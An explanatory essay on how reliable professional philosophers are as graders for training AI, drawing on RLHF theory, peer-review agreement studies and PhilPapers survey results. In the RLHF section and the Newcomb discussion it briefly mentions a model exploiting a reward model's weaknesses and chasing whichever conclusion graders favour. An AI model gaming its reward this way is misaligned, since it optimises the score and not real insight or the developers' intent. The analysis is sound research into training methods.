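# How reliable are professional philosophers' judgments as a reward signal for AI?

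## Reward signals, reliability and the lack of an answer key

Companies train AI language models in stages. In the longest stage, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then write fluently but may still answer questions badly or drift off topic, so later stages train it toward answers that people want. Much of this later training depends on a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. A computer can calculate the score for some tasks, such as arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. For many other tasks, the score begins with graders, whom the developer pays to read the model's answers and rate or compare them.

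Nobody has a list of correct answers about free will, the nature of knowledge or what makes an act wrong, so evaluating a model's answers to philosophical questions mostly requires graders. Professional philosophers are the obvious choice because they know the literature and assess arguments for a living. Their reliability is especially important if they grade one generation of AI after another, as some proposals suggest, because any fault in the grading would have many chances to spread.

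### From a comparison to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to respond to users' questions. Second, graders compare answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which ones the graders prefer. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

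Graders compare answers because, as Lambert explains, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That seems at least partly true of philosophy. A grader comparing two essays on free will may notice that one assumes what it sets out to prove, even if the grader could not have written either.

Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book, gives a real example of a user comparing two answers. The user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The reward model receives the question, both answers and the user's choice, but not the reason for it.

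To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score and treats each choice as a noisy sign of which score is higher. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A's chance of winning is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of A's score, divided by the sum of e raised to the power of each answer's score. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the leader 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. These chances depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both leaves them unchanged, and a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

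Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning answer, so confident mistakes are penalized most. For example, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the winner 88% and about 2.1 if it gave the winner 12%.

When graders split evenly over a pair of answers, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is close to zero, and the pair provides little training signal. When nearly all of them favor one answer, the gap is wide, whatever their reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure. One standard test of a reward model is how often it predicts graders' choices on comparisons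 that the developer held back from training. A reward model could pass that test perfectly by reproducing the graders' mistakes. Developers penalize the language model for straying too far from its starting point because, as Liu and colleagues note, it may otherwise exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

### Mathematics has a checker

Some training needs no graders. In what Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if not. A model asked to add up the prime numbers below 20 gets a 1 for answering 77, whether or not anyone likes its explanation.

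Proofs are harder to check than sums, but computers can check both. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice software does the checking, and Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as Lean code instead of a traditional paper. The code is 17 million lines long, too long for any journal referee to read.

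The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day to certify. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, none of which required anyone to find the argument elegant, plausible or even intelligible. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly that statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

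Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that such code needs testing before anyone relies on it, particularly when an AI wrote it. Still, the code clearly makes a difference. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The three papers it later retracted because of a sign error had no Lean code.

No mathematician can personally verify everything, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a "trust bottleneck". The proof checker Lean eases this problem in mathematics. Philosophers have the same problem, but no equivalent of Lean for most of their questions. A proof checker could confirm that the conclusion of a formalized argument for the existence of God follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true, which is what philosophers usually disagree about. Even for the Riemann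 hypothesis, human experts had to judge whether the formal statement captured what mathematicians meant by it. For "knowledge" or "free will", most of the work is in judging whether a formal definition captures what we mean by the term.

Philosophy may lack an answer key because other fields have split off from it. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* traces physics back to natural philosophy, economics to moral philosophy and psychology to the philosophy of mind. On that account, a line of inquiry tends to become its own field once people have made it precise enough to study separately. The questions left in philosophy departments at any time would then disproportionately be those whose answers nobody yet knows how to check.

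Those questions may still have right answers. Whether a person can be responsible for an act they could not have avoided may well have one, but unlike the name of South Africa's president, nobody can look it up. It also seems different from a question of taste, such as when Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, where perhaps there is nothing to get right beyond what readers like. Philosophers' preferences would settle which answer was better if the goal were only to please philosophers. But if the goal is insight, meaning that the model identifies what is true or what an argument establishes, those preferences are evidence, and all of them could be wrong together.

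### Consistent graders can be consistently wrong

The reliability of a grader's judgments is easy to confuse with their validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree. Validity is how well the judgments measure what they are meant to measure, which here is philosophical insight.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a grader whose judgments are reliable but not valid. The developer asks which answers are helpful, and the grader takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The grader may give the same ratings month after month, but if the developer wanted to know which answers would comfort someone in distress, those ratings consistently measure the wrong thing, and no test of the grader's consistency would reveal the error. A philosopher who took "insightful" to mean "familiar with the recent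 literature" would cause the same problem.

A single grader cannot be accurate without being consistent, because ratings that change at random from week to week don't measure insight or anything else. But the combined ratings of many inconsistent graders can be much more accurate than those of any one grader, depending on the kind of errors they make.

Suppose that graders mark essays out of 100, and that each mark combines the essay's real merit with two kinds of error. Random error, from causes such as a bad mood or a misread paragraph, differs from grader to grader and typically moves a mark by 20 points in either direction. Shared error moves many graders' marks in the same direction; in this example, all the graders overrate essays in a certain style by 10 points. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of graders, so averaging 100 marks cuts it from 20 points to 2 but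 leaves the shared error at 10. With 10,000 graders, the random error falls to 0.2 points, but the average mark for essays in that style is still about 10 points too high.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists mistakes and disagreements among graders as problems in ordinary preference data, along with habits that bias many graders in the same direction, such as mistaking longer answers for more helpful ones or preferring fluent wrong answers. Among philosophers, the obvious possible source of shared bias is fashion, meaning the topics, styles and positions that a community favors at a given time for reasons other than their merit. If graders prefer both fashionable answers and good ones, a reward model cannot distinguish between them, and training will produce more fashionable answers.

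Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions for safely treating disagreement among graders as mostly random: the graders share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold stable views about it, and the way the developer asks does not distort their replies. None of these conditions is guaranteed with philosophers. Philosophers dispute what counts as good philosophy, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even a sophisticated person may have no stable opinion on a question they have never considered.

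### Measuring agreement

Researchers report reliability in several ways, and two statistics are very common. One, the intraclass correlation, suits scores on a scale. When several graders mark the same set of essays, the marks vary partly because the essays differ and partly because the graders do. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from the essays. At 1, every grader gives a particular essay the same mark, while at 0, knowing which essay was graded doesn't help you predict the mark. At 0.3, differences between the essays account for 30% of the variation, and the graders and chance account for the rest.

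Cohen's kappa suits verdicts such as "accept" and "reject". It corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck, and the correction can be large. Take two journal referees who each reject 80% of the papers they read and who agree on 74% of them. For 100 papers, their verdicts must fall out like this:

| | Second referee rejects | Second referee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First referee rejects | 67 | 13 |
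| First referee accepts | 13 | 7 |

Agreement on 74 papers out of 100 sounds respectable. But two referees who rejected 80% of papers by rolling dice would both reject 64 of them (0.8 × 0.8) and both accept 4 (0.2 × 0.2), and so agree on 68. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that there could have been:

kappa = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32 ≈ 0.19

The scale runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, so these referees are about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. The table shows that they agree poorly on which papers to accept. Of the 20 papers that the first referee would accept, the second would accept only 7.

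Neither statistic can show that graders are right, because errors they share raise both. If every grader overrates the same fashionable essays, those essays get high marks no matter who reads them, and the overrating appears in the intraclass correlation as a real difference between essays. A high figure for philosophers would therefore be about as consistent with shared fashion as with insight. A low figure would be a reason not to rely on any single philosopher, though the average of fifty might still be good. A developer needs to know how much of philosophers' disagreement is random, since paying more graders can reduce its effect, and how much of their agreement is shared error, since adding graders of the same kind would not correct it.

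### What the philosopher is rating

The answer could depend on what the developer asks for. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. It reads three, and it is three. She has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but does she know what time it is?

A model might reply that she does not know, and that knowledge must therefore be more than true belief backed by a good reason. A philosopher could grade the verdict that she does not know, the general conclusion about what knowledge is, or the quality of the argument. Grading the argument means judging how well the verdict supports the conclusion and whether the model noticed a way to avoid the conclusion, such as denying that a stopped clock gives anyone a good reason. These grades can differ, since a philosopher who rejects the conclusion may still agree with the verdict and admire the argument.

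The evidence differs for philosophers' conclusions, their verdicts on cases and their judgments of argument quality. Surveys record which conclusions philosophers hold, and career data can help show what predicts those views. Experiments on verdicts about cases vary the order or wording to see whether the answers change. Journals' referee records include judgments of argument quality, though referees also weigh whether a paper is new and whether it suits the journal. Good results for one kind of judgment would not automatically apply to the others.

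When a philosopher prefers one answer to another, the reward model gets the same data point whether the philosopher preferred the thesis or the reasoning. Developers can separate the two with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. For example, a rubric could give points for meeting the strongest objection and none for reaching a given conclusion. But in the template for science questions that Lambert reprints, the rubric's author works from a reference answer. In philosophy, somebody must first decide which objection is the strongest, and that also takes a philosopher's judgment.

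## How often journal referees agree

Philosophers already grade one another's arguments when they referee for journals. An editor sends a promising paper to one or more specialists, usually without the author's name, and they recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. When two referees read the same paper independently, comparing their recommendations directly tests their reliability. Philosophy journals must have thousands of these pairs of recommendations on file, but published figures on how often referees agree are scarce.

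Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, noted that the vast literature on peer review had left philosophy out. They wrote to the editors of 25 general philosophy journals, and 17 replied. About 63% of these editors sometimes decided on a paper from a single report, so there was no second report to compare it with. The American Philosophical Association's APA Journal Survey collects authors' accounts of how journals treated their papers. Its *Journal of Philosophy* page lists an average of 1.5 referees per paper, and its *Erkenntnis* page lists 1.9. These averages are rough because authors choose whether to take part.

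Lee and Schunn also obtained 423 reviews of 221 papers that philosophers and psychologists had submitted to the Cognitive Science Society's 2007 conference. Two coders rated the tone of each review without knowing the referee's field. Referees in the two fields gave similar amounts of praise and criticism, but 13% of the philosophy reviews contained inflammatory criticism, compared with 7% of the psychology reviews. Among philosophy reviews that recommended rejection, the share was almost a third. The conference had no formal quota, yet it rejected about 41% of the philosophy papers and only 20% of the psychology papers. Many of the papers counted as philosophy also listed other fields. The coders agreed on the tone of the reviews over 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often two referees agreed about a paper.

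A grader who is equally harsh on every answer would do little harm in training, because only the differences between scores matter. Harshness is a problem if it falls more heavily on some kinds of answer, and some philosophers suspect that it does. In *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Richard Yetter Chappell complains that referees too often reject a paper just because they can think of objections to it. This habit would penalize bold theses more than modest ones, since bold theses usually attract more objections.

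Tom Hurka made a related complaint in a comment on a Daily Nous post about the philosophy journal Ergo, *Ergo Eliminates "Major Revisions" Option for Editors and Referees* (2024). After ten years as an editor at the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, Hurka had concluded that revising for referees often made papers worse, because authors buried a strong, original idea under replies to idiosyncratic objections. These are only impressions, but if they are right, a model trained to please such referees could learn to bury its ideas too.

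### Low agreement in other fields

For agreement statistics, we have to look outside philosophy. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in referees' ratings came from differences between the manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17, slightly below the kappa for the two imaginary referees in the previous section.

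Even 0.34 may be too high. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, and when Bornmann and colleagues used a statistical model that gives large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23.

Referees of grant proposals and conference papers agree no more than journal referees do. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), the philosopher Carole Lee collected figures for grants from the US National Science Foundation and the Australian Research Council. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (2025) gives the correlation between pairs of referees at two conferences, which we can read much like an intraclass correlation.

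| What the referees judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts, 48 studies | 0.34 | Bornmann and colleagues |
| US grants, economics | 0.37 | Lee |
| US grants, solid-state physics | 0.32 | Lee |
| US grants, chemical dynamics | 0.25 | Lee |
| Australian grants, social sciences and humanities | 0.21 | Lee |
| Australian grants, physical sciences | 0.19 | Lee |
| ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference | 0.36 | *Paper scoring* |
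| CCN, a computational neuroscience conference | 0.16 | *Paper scoring* |

For comparison, Lee gives about 0.6 for people marking essays and about 0.2 for people interpreting Rorschach inkblots. With about four referees per proposal, the Australian figures rose to about 0.47, still below the 0.6 for a single essay marker.

The organizers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, measured agreement between whole committees rather than individual referees. In 2014 and 2021, they gave about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of each other's choices. At that acceptance rate, the observed results correspond to a kappa of about 0.33. This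 is roughly double the average for individual referees, as we might expect from committees that combine several reports.

None of these numbers transfers directly to philosophy. Bornmann and colleagues grouped their studies by field but had no category for the humanities. The Australian figure of 0.21 comes closest, but it combines the humanities with the social sciences and covers research proposals rather than finished arguments. Machine-learning referees often have experimental results to assess, which philosophy papers rarely include.

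Agreement is probably low among philosophy referees too. It is low in every field in the table, including the physical sciences, where referees share far more methods and background assumptions than philosophers do.

If a philosophy journal reported only raw agreement, its referees could easily seem reliable. Lee and Schunn found that philosophy journals rejected about 92% of submissions on average. If referees recommended rejection that often, they would agree on 85% of papers by chance alone.

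### Editors choose the papers and the referees

Even a philosophy journal's complete records would give a distorted picture of how much philosophers agree, because editors choose which papers to send out for review and who reviews them.

Many papers never reach a referee. In Lee and Schunn's survey, 93% of editors practiced desk rejection, which means rejecting a paper without consulting anyone, and they did this to between 2% and 65% of submissions. Under Ergo's *Peer Review Policy*, editors desk-reject a paper if they think it has less than a 50% chance of acceptance. Ergo desk-rejects about two thirds of its submissions. Referees would probably have agreed most easily on the papers that editors desk-reject.

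To see how much this could matter, imagine that the merit of submitted papers typically varies by 10 points around the average, and that a referee's error is typically 14 points. Variation is calculated from squares, so the intraclass correlation is

10² / (10² + 14²) = 100 / 296 ≈ 0.34

which happens to be Bornmann and colleagues' average. If desk rejection removes enough weak papers to cut the spread in merit from 10 points to 7, the correlation falls to 49 / 245 = 0.20. The referees are exactly as good as before, but the papers have become more alike.

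AI developers should expect the same effect. Graders who compare a muddled answer with an excellent one will probably agree. As a model improves, its answers to a given question may become closer in quality, and then graders will agree less. Agreement at a selective journal might therefore understate how well philosophers would grade answers of mixed quality, but be a fair guide to how well they would choose among good ones.

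Editors also choose which papers get another report. Some ask for one when the first is positive, or when two reports conflict, so a paper that one referee dismisses may never get a second reading. Half of the editors in Lee and Schunn's survey considered choosing a referee whose views opposed the author's, and 38% considered choosing referees who differed from each other. Both practices would lower agreement. But half also considered whether a referee had published in the journal before, which may raise agreement, since those referees have already met the journal's standards and might share its editors' tastes. When an author revises a paper for Ergo, the editor sends it back, preferably to the referees who asked for the changes, so their approval of the new version is hardly an independent judgment.

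Verdicts also depend on a journal's budget. Ergo stopped offering "major revisions" as a verdict in 2024, chiefly because it could afford to publish only about 50 papers a year and was receiving well over 1,000. A referee who finds a paper very promising but in need of substantial work now has to recommend rejection. The referee's opinion of such papers hasn't changed, but a reward model trained on the verdicts would score them lower.

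Editors' final decisions are an even less direct measure of merit. About 40% of the editors in Lee and Schunn's survey never or rarely accepted a paper that had received one negative report, while only 20% said they would not reject a paper that had received one positive report. Giving critics a near-veto is a practical way to choose 50 papers from 1,000. In AI training, the same rule would favor answers that nobody objects to over answers that some philosophers think are brilliant and others reject.

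### Shared skill and shared taste look the same

Mathematics seems a useful contrast because its referees can check proofs. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, compared referees' agreement at conferences in mathematical fields, mostly theoretical computer science, with agreement in neuroscience and information science. Agreement seemed higher in the mathematical fields. Checkable proofs may not explain the difference, though, because mathematical referees also judge whether a result is new and surprising, and their single recommendation combines all of these judgments.

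Take 100 papers, 20 of which contain a fatal flaw. Two referees spot every flaw and reject those 20 papers. Their tastes are unrelated, and each has an even chance of liking any of the 80 sound papers. On average, they will both accept 20 of the sound papers, both reject 20 and split over the other 40. Altogether they agree on 60 papers out of 100. Each accepts 40% of the papers, so they would agree on 52 by chance (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52), and

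kappa = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.17

That matches the low average in Bornmann and colleagues' data, although these referees never miss a flaw. If each missed one flaw in five, kappa would fall only to about 0.11. If their skill stayed the same but their tastes converged, so that they agreed on 70% of the sound papers instead of 50%, kappa would rise to 0.50. The higher agreement in mathematical fields could therefore come from shared taste as well as from proofs. Only half of the mathematics editors surveyed by Geist and colleagues thought a referee should check all of the proofs in detail.

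Kappa would still be 0.17 if the 20 papers had no fatal flaw but defended an unfashionable position, and both referees rejected them for that reason. It therefore can't distinguish a shared ability to spot bad arguments from a shared prejudice. *Unjournal data update*, from The Unjournal, an organization that commissions evaluations of research, accepts this possibility but still treats high agreement as a reason for more confidence that the scores measure something real. That is fair where shared prejudice is unlikely, but in philosophy it is one of the main things we would want to rule out. A journal could not do so from its verdicts alone, because it would need some papers whose flaws it already knew about.

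### Disagreement can be reasonable

Psychologists who study peer review tend to treat low agreement between referees as a sign that peer review does not work, as they would with an intelligence test. Lee objects that this assumes each paper has a single hidden level of quality that every referee is trying to measure. An editor may choose one referee to check the statistics and another to check the theory, and a paper can be strong in one and weak in the other.

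Referees can also share criteria and apply them differently. Lee takes this point from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who observed that two scientists may both value accuracy and still disagree about which of two theories is more accurate. They may disagree about which phenomena a theory most needs to get right. Similarly, two referees who both value originality might disagree about whether a paper is original.

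Lee cites some evidence for this view from a study of more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to psychology journals. Pairs of referees rarely made the same criticism, but they also rarely contradicted each other. They mostly wrote about different aspects of the manuscript. Lee does not claim that all disagreement is reasonable, and leaves open how much of it is.

This is a good defense of journals, since an editor can learn more from two different criticisms than from the same one twice. It is a much weaker defense of a reward signal, because the reward model is trained without the graders' reasons. If half of the graders care most about originality and half about rigor, they will split evenly between an original but careless answer and a rigorous but dull one. The reward model will then score the two answers as equally good, though there may be no grader who thinks they are.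 Hiring more graders of both kinds would only make that result more precise. The developer could ask for separate scores for originality and rigor, but would still have to decide how to weight them, and philosophers disagree about that too.

Lee accepts that even when referees disagree reasonably, an author's success depends partly on luck. When researchers had a new panel of experts rate proposals to the National Science Foundation, the new ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the funding decisions. Lee suggests that a field can organize itself to cope. Philosophy has many respected journals, so an unlucky author can try another. One commenter on Daily Nous described a paper that a journal rejected after a single, very negative report. At another journal, which the commenter considered equally good, three referees reported on the paper favorably.

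But resubmitting to other journals helps weak papers as well as good ones. A paper with a 10% chance of acceptance at each journal has a 65% chance of being accepted by at least one of ten, if the journals' decisions are independent. Training a language model carries a similar risk on a much larger scale, because the model produces many answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, including any that the reward model overrates.

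Journals' shortlists may not be very good either. In *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, Esarey, a political scientist, simulated journals whose referees and readers disagree about what makes a paper good, as they do at general-interest journals. Under every review system he simulated, the average reader would judge that most accepted papers fell short of the journal's standards. Better papers were more likely to be accepted, but luck also had a strong influence.

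### Finding mistakes and lending credibility

Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat to the Effectiveness…*, argues that critics overemphasize agreement. Wray holds that peer review is effective at finding mistakes, and that disagreement need not matter much for that purpose. If two referees each have an independent 60% chance of noticing an error, there is an 84% chance that at least one will notice it and a 48% chance that they will disagree about whether the paper contains an error.

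Developers could use this by collecting philosophers' objections as well as their preferences. When a grader points out that an argument assumes its own conclusion, other graders can check. Wray's defense works best where people can recognize a mistake once someone points it out, as they often can in science and sometimes can in philosophy. But philosophers may disagree about whether something is a fatal mistake or a bold premise. If Chappell is right that referees reject papers just because they can think of objections, then counting objections would be a poor way to score answers, and someone would have to judge which objections succeed.

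The philosopher Neil Levy defends journals on different grounds. According to a review by Habgood-Coote, Levy argues that readers should read published papers more charitably than unpublished ones, because published papers carry the journal's credibility. Habgood-Coote thinks this could mean either that publication and a good reception are further evidence that a paper is excellent, or that they make the paper better. Either way, a referee who rejected a manuscript that later became famous was not necessarily wrong at the time.

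Lee and Schunn recount a classic experiment in which researchers resubmitted articles to the prestigious psychology journals that had already published them, this time under fictitious names at low-prestige institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, and referees cited "serious methodological flaws". On Levy's view, part of what looks like unreliability or snobbery might be rational, because the referees had less reason to give the authors the benefit of the doubt.

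That does not help a developer who needs the same answer to get the same score each time. If graders rate a paragraph more highly when they believe a famous philosopher wrote it, part of their score is due to the name. The developer can hide the name, but the graders must still decide how charitably to read the paragraph, and they may disagree about whether it is profound or empty. Showing them the source would probably make their scores more consistent but also create what Habgood-Coote calls a Matthew effect, in which credit goes to those who already have it. Graders who knew an answer came from a highly rated model might read it more generously, and their scores would then raise the model's rating further.

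## What surveys show about philosophers' disagreement

Philosophy journals publish little about how often their referees agree, but there is good evidence on how often philosophers agree about conclusions. In October 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 other philosophers to take the PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Everyone answered 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from 60 additional ones, and about half went on to answer all 100. Most questions offered two to four positions, which respondents could accept or lean toward. They could also combine positions, write in a different one or decline to choose.

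The survey mostly covers analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments. About 80% of respondents described their work as analytic. Outside six English-speaking countries, Bourget and Chalmers invited only philosophers who had published in English. They included no questions from non-Western or non-analytic traditions because they couldn't find any that would work as multiple choice and be familiar to enough respondents. Philosophers worldwide probably disagree more than these respondents do.

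The table below covers eight of the main questions. One is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is almost always right has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Should you take one box or both?

| Question | Main answers | Other | Chance that two philosophers match |
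|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes 80%; no, reality is mental 7%; no, we can't know 5% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Can we know some things independently of experience? | Yes 73%, no 18% | 9% | 0.57 |
| Is there a god? | No 67%, yes 19% | 14% | 0.50 |
| Are there objective moral facts (moral realism)? | Yes 62%, no 26% | 12% | 0.47 |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if earlier events determine our choices 59%; yes, but only if they don't 19%; no 11% | 11% | 0.41 |
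| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% | 16% | 0.40 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes 39%, take one 31% | 30% | 0.34 |
| What is the basis of ethics? | Virtue 25%, consequences 21%, duty 20% | 34% | 0.26 |

For the last question, "other" includes the 15% or so who chose more than one theory. Some of the other rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few people chose two answers.

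### One label from one philosopher

Suppose a developer wants to label a model's conclusions as right or wrong and asks one randomly chosen philosopher about each question. How often would a second philosopher have given the same label? They match if both choose the first answer, both choose the second, and so on, so we square each answer's share and add up the results. For moral realism, this gives

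0.621² + 0.261² + 0.118² = 0.386 + 0.068 + 0.014 ≈ 0.47

and for Newcomb's problem,

0.390² + 0.312² + 0.302² = 0.152 + 0.097 + 0.091 ≈ 0.34

Two philosophers choosing at random among three labels would agree 33% of the time. On Newcomb's problem, knowing one philosopher's answer therefore barely helps the developer predict another's.

Even these figures overstate agreement, because they count two "other" answers as a match when one philosopher might think the question is confused and the other might be undecided. If we count only matches on a definite answer, the chance falls to 0.45 for moral realism, 0.25 for Newcomb's problem and 0.15 for the basis of ethics.

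With thousands of labels, the developer could measure very precisely the share of philosophers who accept moral realism. But that share is not the probability that moral realism is true, and a reward model trained on the labels would score realist answers higher because of it.

We can estimate how much higher the more popular answer would score in an extreme case, where graders always prefer the answer whose conclusion they share and those with other views don't vote. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that graders prefer the first. Moral realists outnumber anti-realists by 62.1% to 26.1%, so a realist answer would lead by ln(62.1 / 26.1) ≈ 0.87 points. In Newcomb's problem, an answer that recommends taking both boxes would lead by only ln(39.0 / 31.2) ≈ 0.22 points. Although philosophers are almost evenly split on that problem,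 a model trained to raise its score could end up recommending both boxes nearly every time, because that would score best. The penalty for moving away from the model's starting point might prevent this.

Real graders would presumably reward some good arguments for views they reject, so the calculation applies only to the extent that they reward conclusions they agree with.

### How views changed between 2009 and 2020

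Bourget and Chalmers had asked 30 of the same questions in 2009. To compare the two years, they looked at philosophers in about 100 similar departments and calculated each position's swing, which is roughly how much its support rose or fell relative to rival positions. The largest swing was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for counting as "knowing" something are the same in every conversation. Most swings were much smaller.

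Some of the larger swings are hard to interpret. There was a 6.7-point swing toward non-classical logics, which reject some standard rule such as that every statement is either true or false, but the share of philosophers who favored them rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%. Most of the swing came from a drop in support for classical logic, from 51.6% to 39.8%, while "other" answers rose by ten points. The 2020 form made it easier to choose more than one answer, which may account for part of the change.

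Small changes in opinion can still change the label a developer assigns by majority vote. In 2009, more philosophers considered aesthetic value objective than subjective, by 41.0% to 34.5%. By 2020, subjectivism led by 38.1% to 37.8%, a difference of about two people. Objectivism still led among all 1,785 respondents in 2020, who came from a wider range of departments, so the label would have depended on both the year and which philosophers the developer asked.

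Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took both surveys. Most swings in this group were under 2 percentage points, which supports the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. But the share who would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, and the share who deny free will fell from 14.8% to 9.5%.

However, a swing is a net change. If 15 people in 100 came to believe that the mind is physical and 15 others stopped believing it, the swing would be zero, even though 30 people had changed their minds. To measure how reliable individual philosophers are, we would need to know how many gave the same answer both times.

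If philosophers' views are as stable as they seem, their disagreement about conclusions is mostly not random error, such as the effect of a bad mood or a misread paragraph. A moral realist would probably still be one if the developer asked again next month. The developer could average out individual differences by asking more philosophers, but the result would still depend on the mix of views in the pool. That mix can change as new people enter the profession, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, younger respondents were more likely to favor veganism. Stability is also no evidence of truth, since moral realists and anti-realists can't both be right, however long they hold their views.

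### Specialists and volunteers

A developer might try to get better labels by hiring specialists. Bourget and Chalmers compared philosophers who specialize in a question's field with everyone else, leaving out "other" answers, and found some very large differences:

| Position | Specialists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| There is a god | 78% | 17% |
| Aesthetic value is objective | 75% | 53% |
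| Race is social | 96% | 72% |
| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | 23% | 46% |
| Classical logic | 54% | 73% |
| What counts as "knowing" depends on the conversation | 50% | 71% |

Whether specialists' judgments deserve extra weight depends on how they came to their views. If decision theorists favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because they have studied the arguments more closely, a developer should give their judgments more weight. But many philosophers of religion probably believed in God before they chose the field, so hiring them would probably select for people who already held that belief. Bourget and Chalmers note that their data can't show whether specialization changed people's views or their views led them to specialize.

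The choice of graders could reverse which answers get the higher reward. If graders all voted for their own conclusions, atheist answers would score about 1.6 points higher than theist answers among non-specialists, but about 1.3 points lower among philosophers of religion.

Specialists sometimes agree with each other more than other philosophers do, and sometimes less. Decision theorists favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by more than three to one, while other philosophers are nearly evenly split. But logicians are more divided than other philosophers about classical logic, perhaps because they know the alternatives better. A developer who hired specialists to make the labels more consistent would sometimes make them less consistent.

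The 23% who completed the survey may also differ from the 77% who didn't. Bourget and Chalmers used publication records to estimate the specialties of everyone they invited, and first names to estimate gender. Philosophers who work on metaphysics (the study of what exists) and epistemology (the study of knowledge) were overrepresented among respondents by about half. Women were underrepresented by about a quarter, and specialists in particular traditions, such as continental or Asian philosophy, by about half.

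Bourget and Chalmers then reweighted the answers to match the invited group. Few results moved by more than 3 percentage points, and support for moral realism fell by only about 2. The largest change was in the share who think a contradiction can't be true, which fell from 54% to 45%.

This is reassuring, but reweighting only corrects for the traits that Bourget and Chalmers could estimate. It assumes that, within each specialty and gender, the people who responded think like those who didn't. Without an assumption like this, anywhere from 14% to 91% of the invited philosophers could be moral realists, although the extremes would require everyone who didn't respond to have the same view.

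In the survey, respondents who answered more questions than required were slightly more likely to be men and to be analytic philosophers. Philosophers who grade AI answers will also be volunteers, and some will grade far more than others, so a developer would need to check its graders for similar patterns.

### From disagreement to unreliability

If a question has one right answer, disagreement limits how many people can have found it. No answer to Newcomb's problem attracted more than 39% of respondents, so at least 61% failed to give the right one. For moral realism, the minimum is 38%. Both shares could be higher, because the most popular answer may be wrong. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that even if philosophers did agree, their agreement would often be no evidence that they were right.

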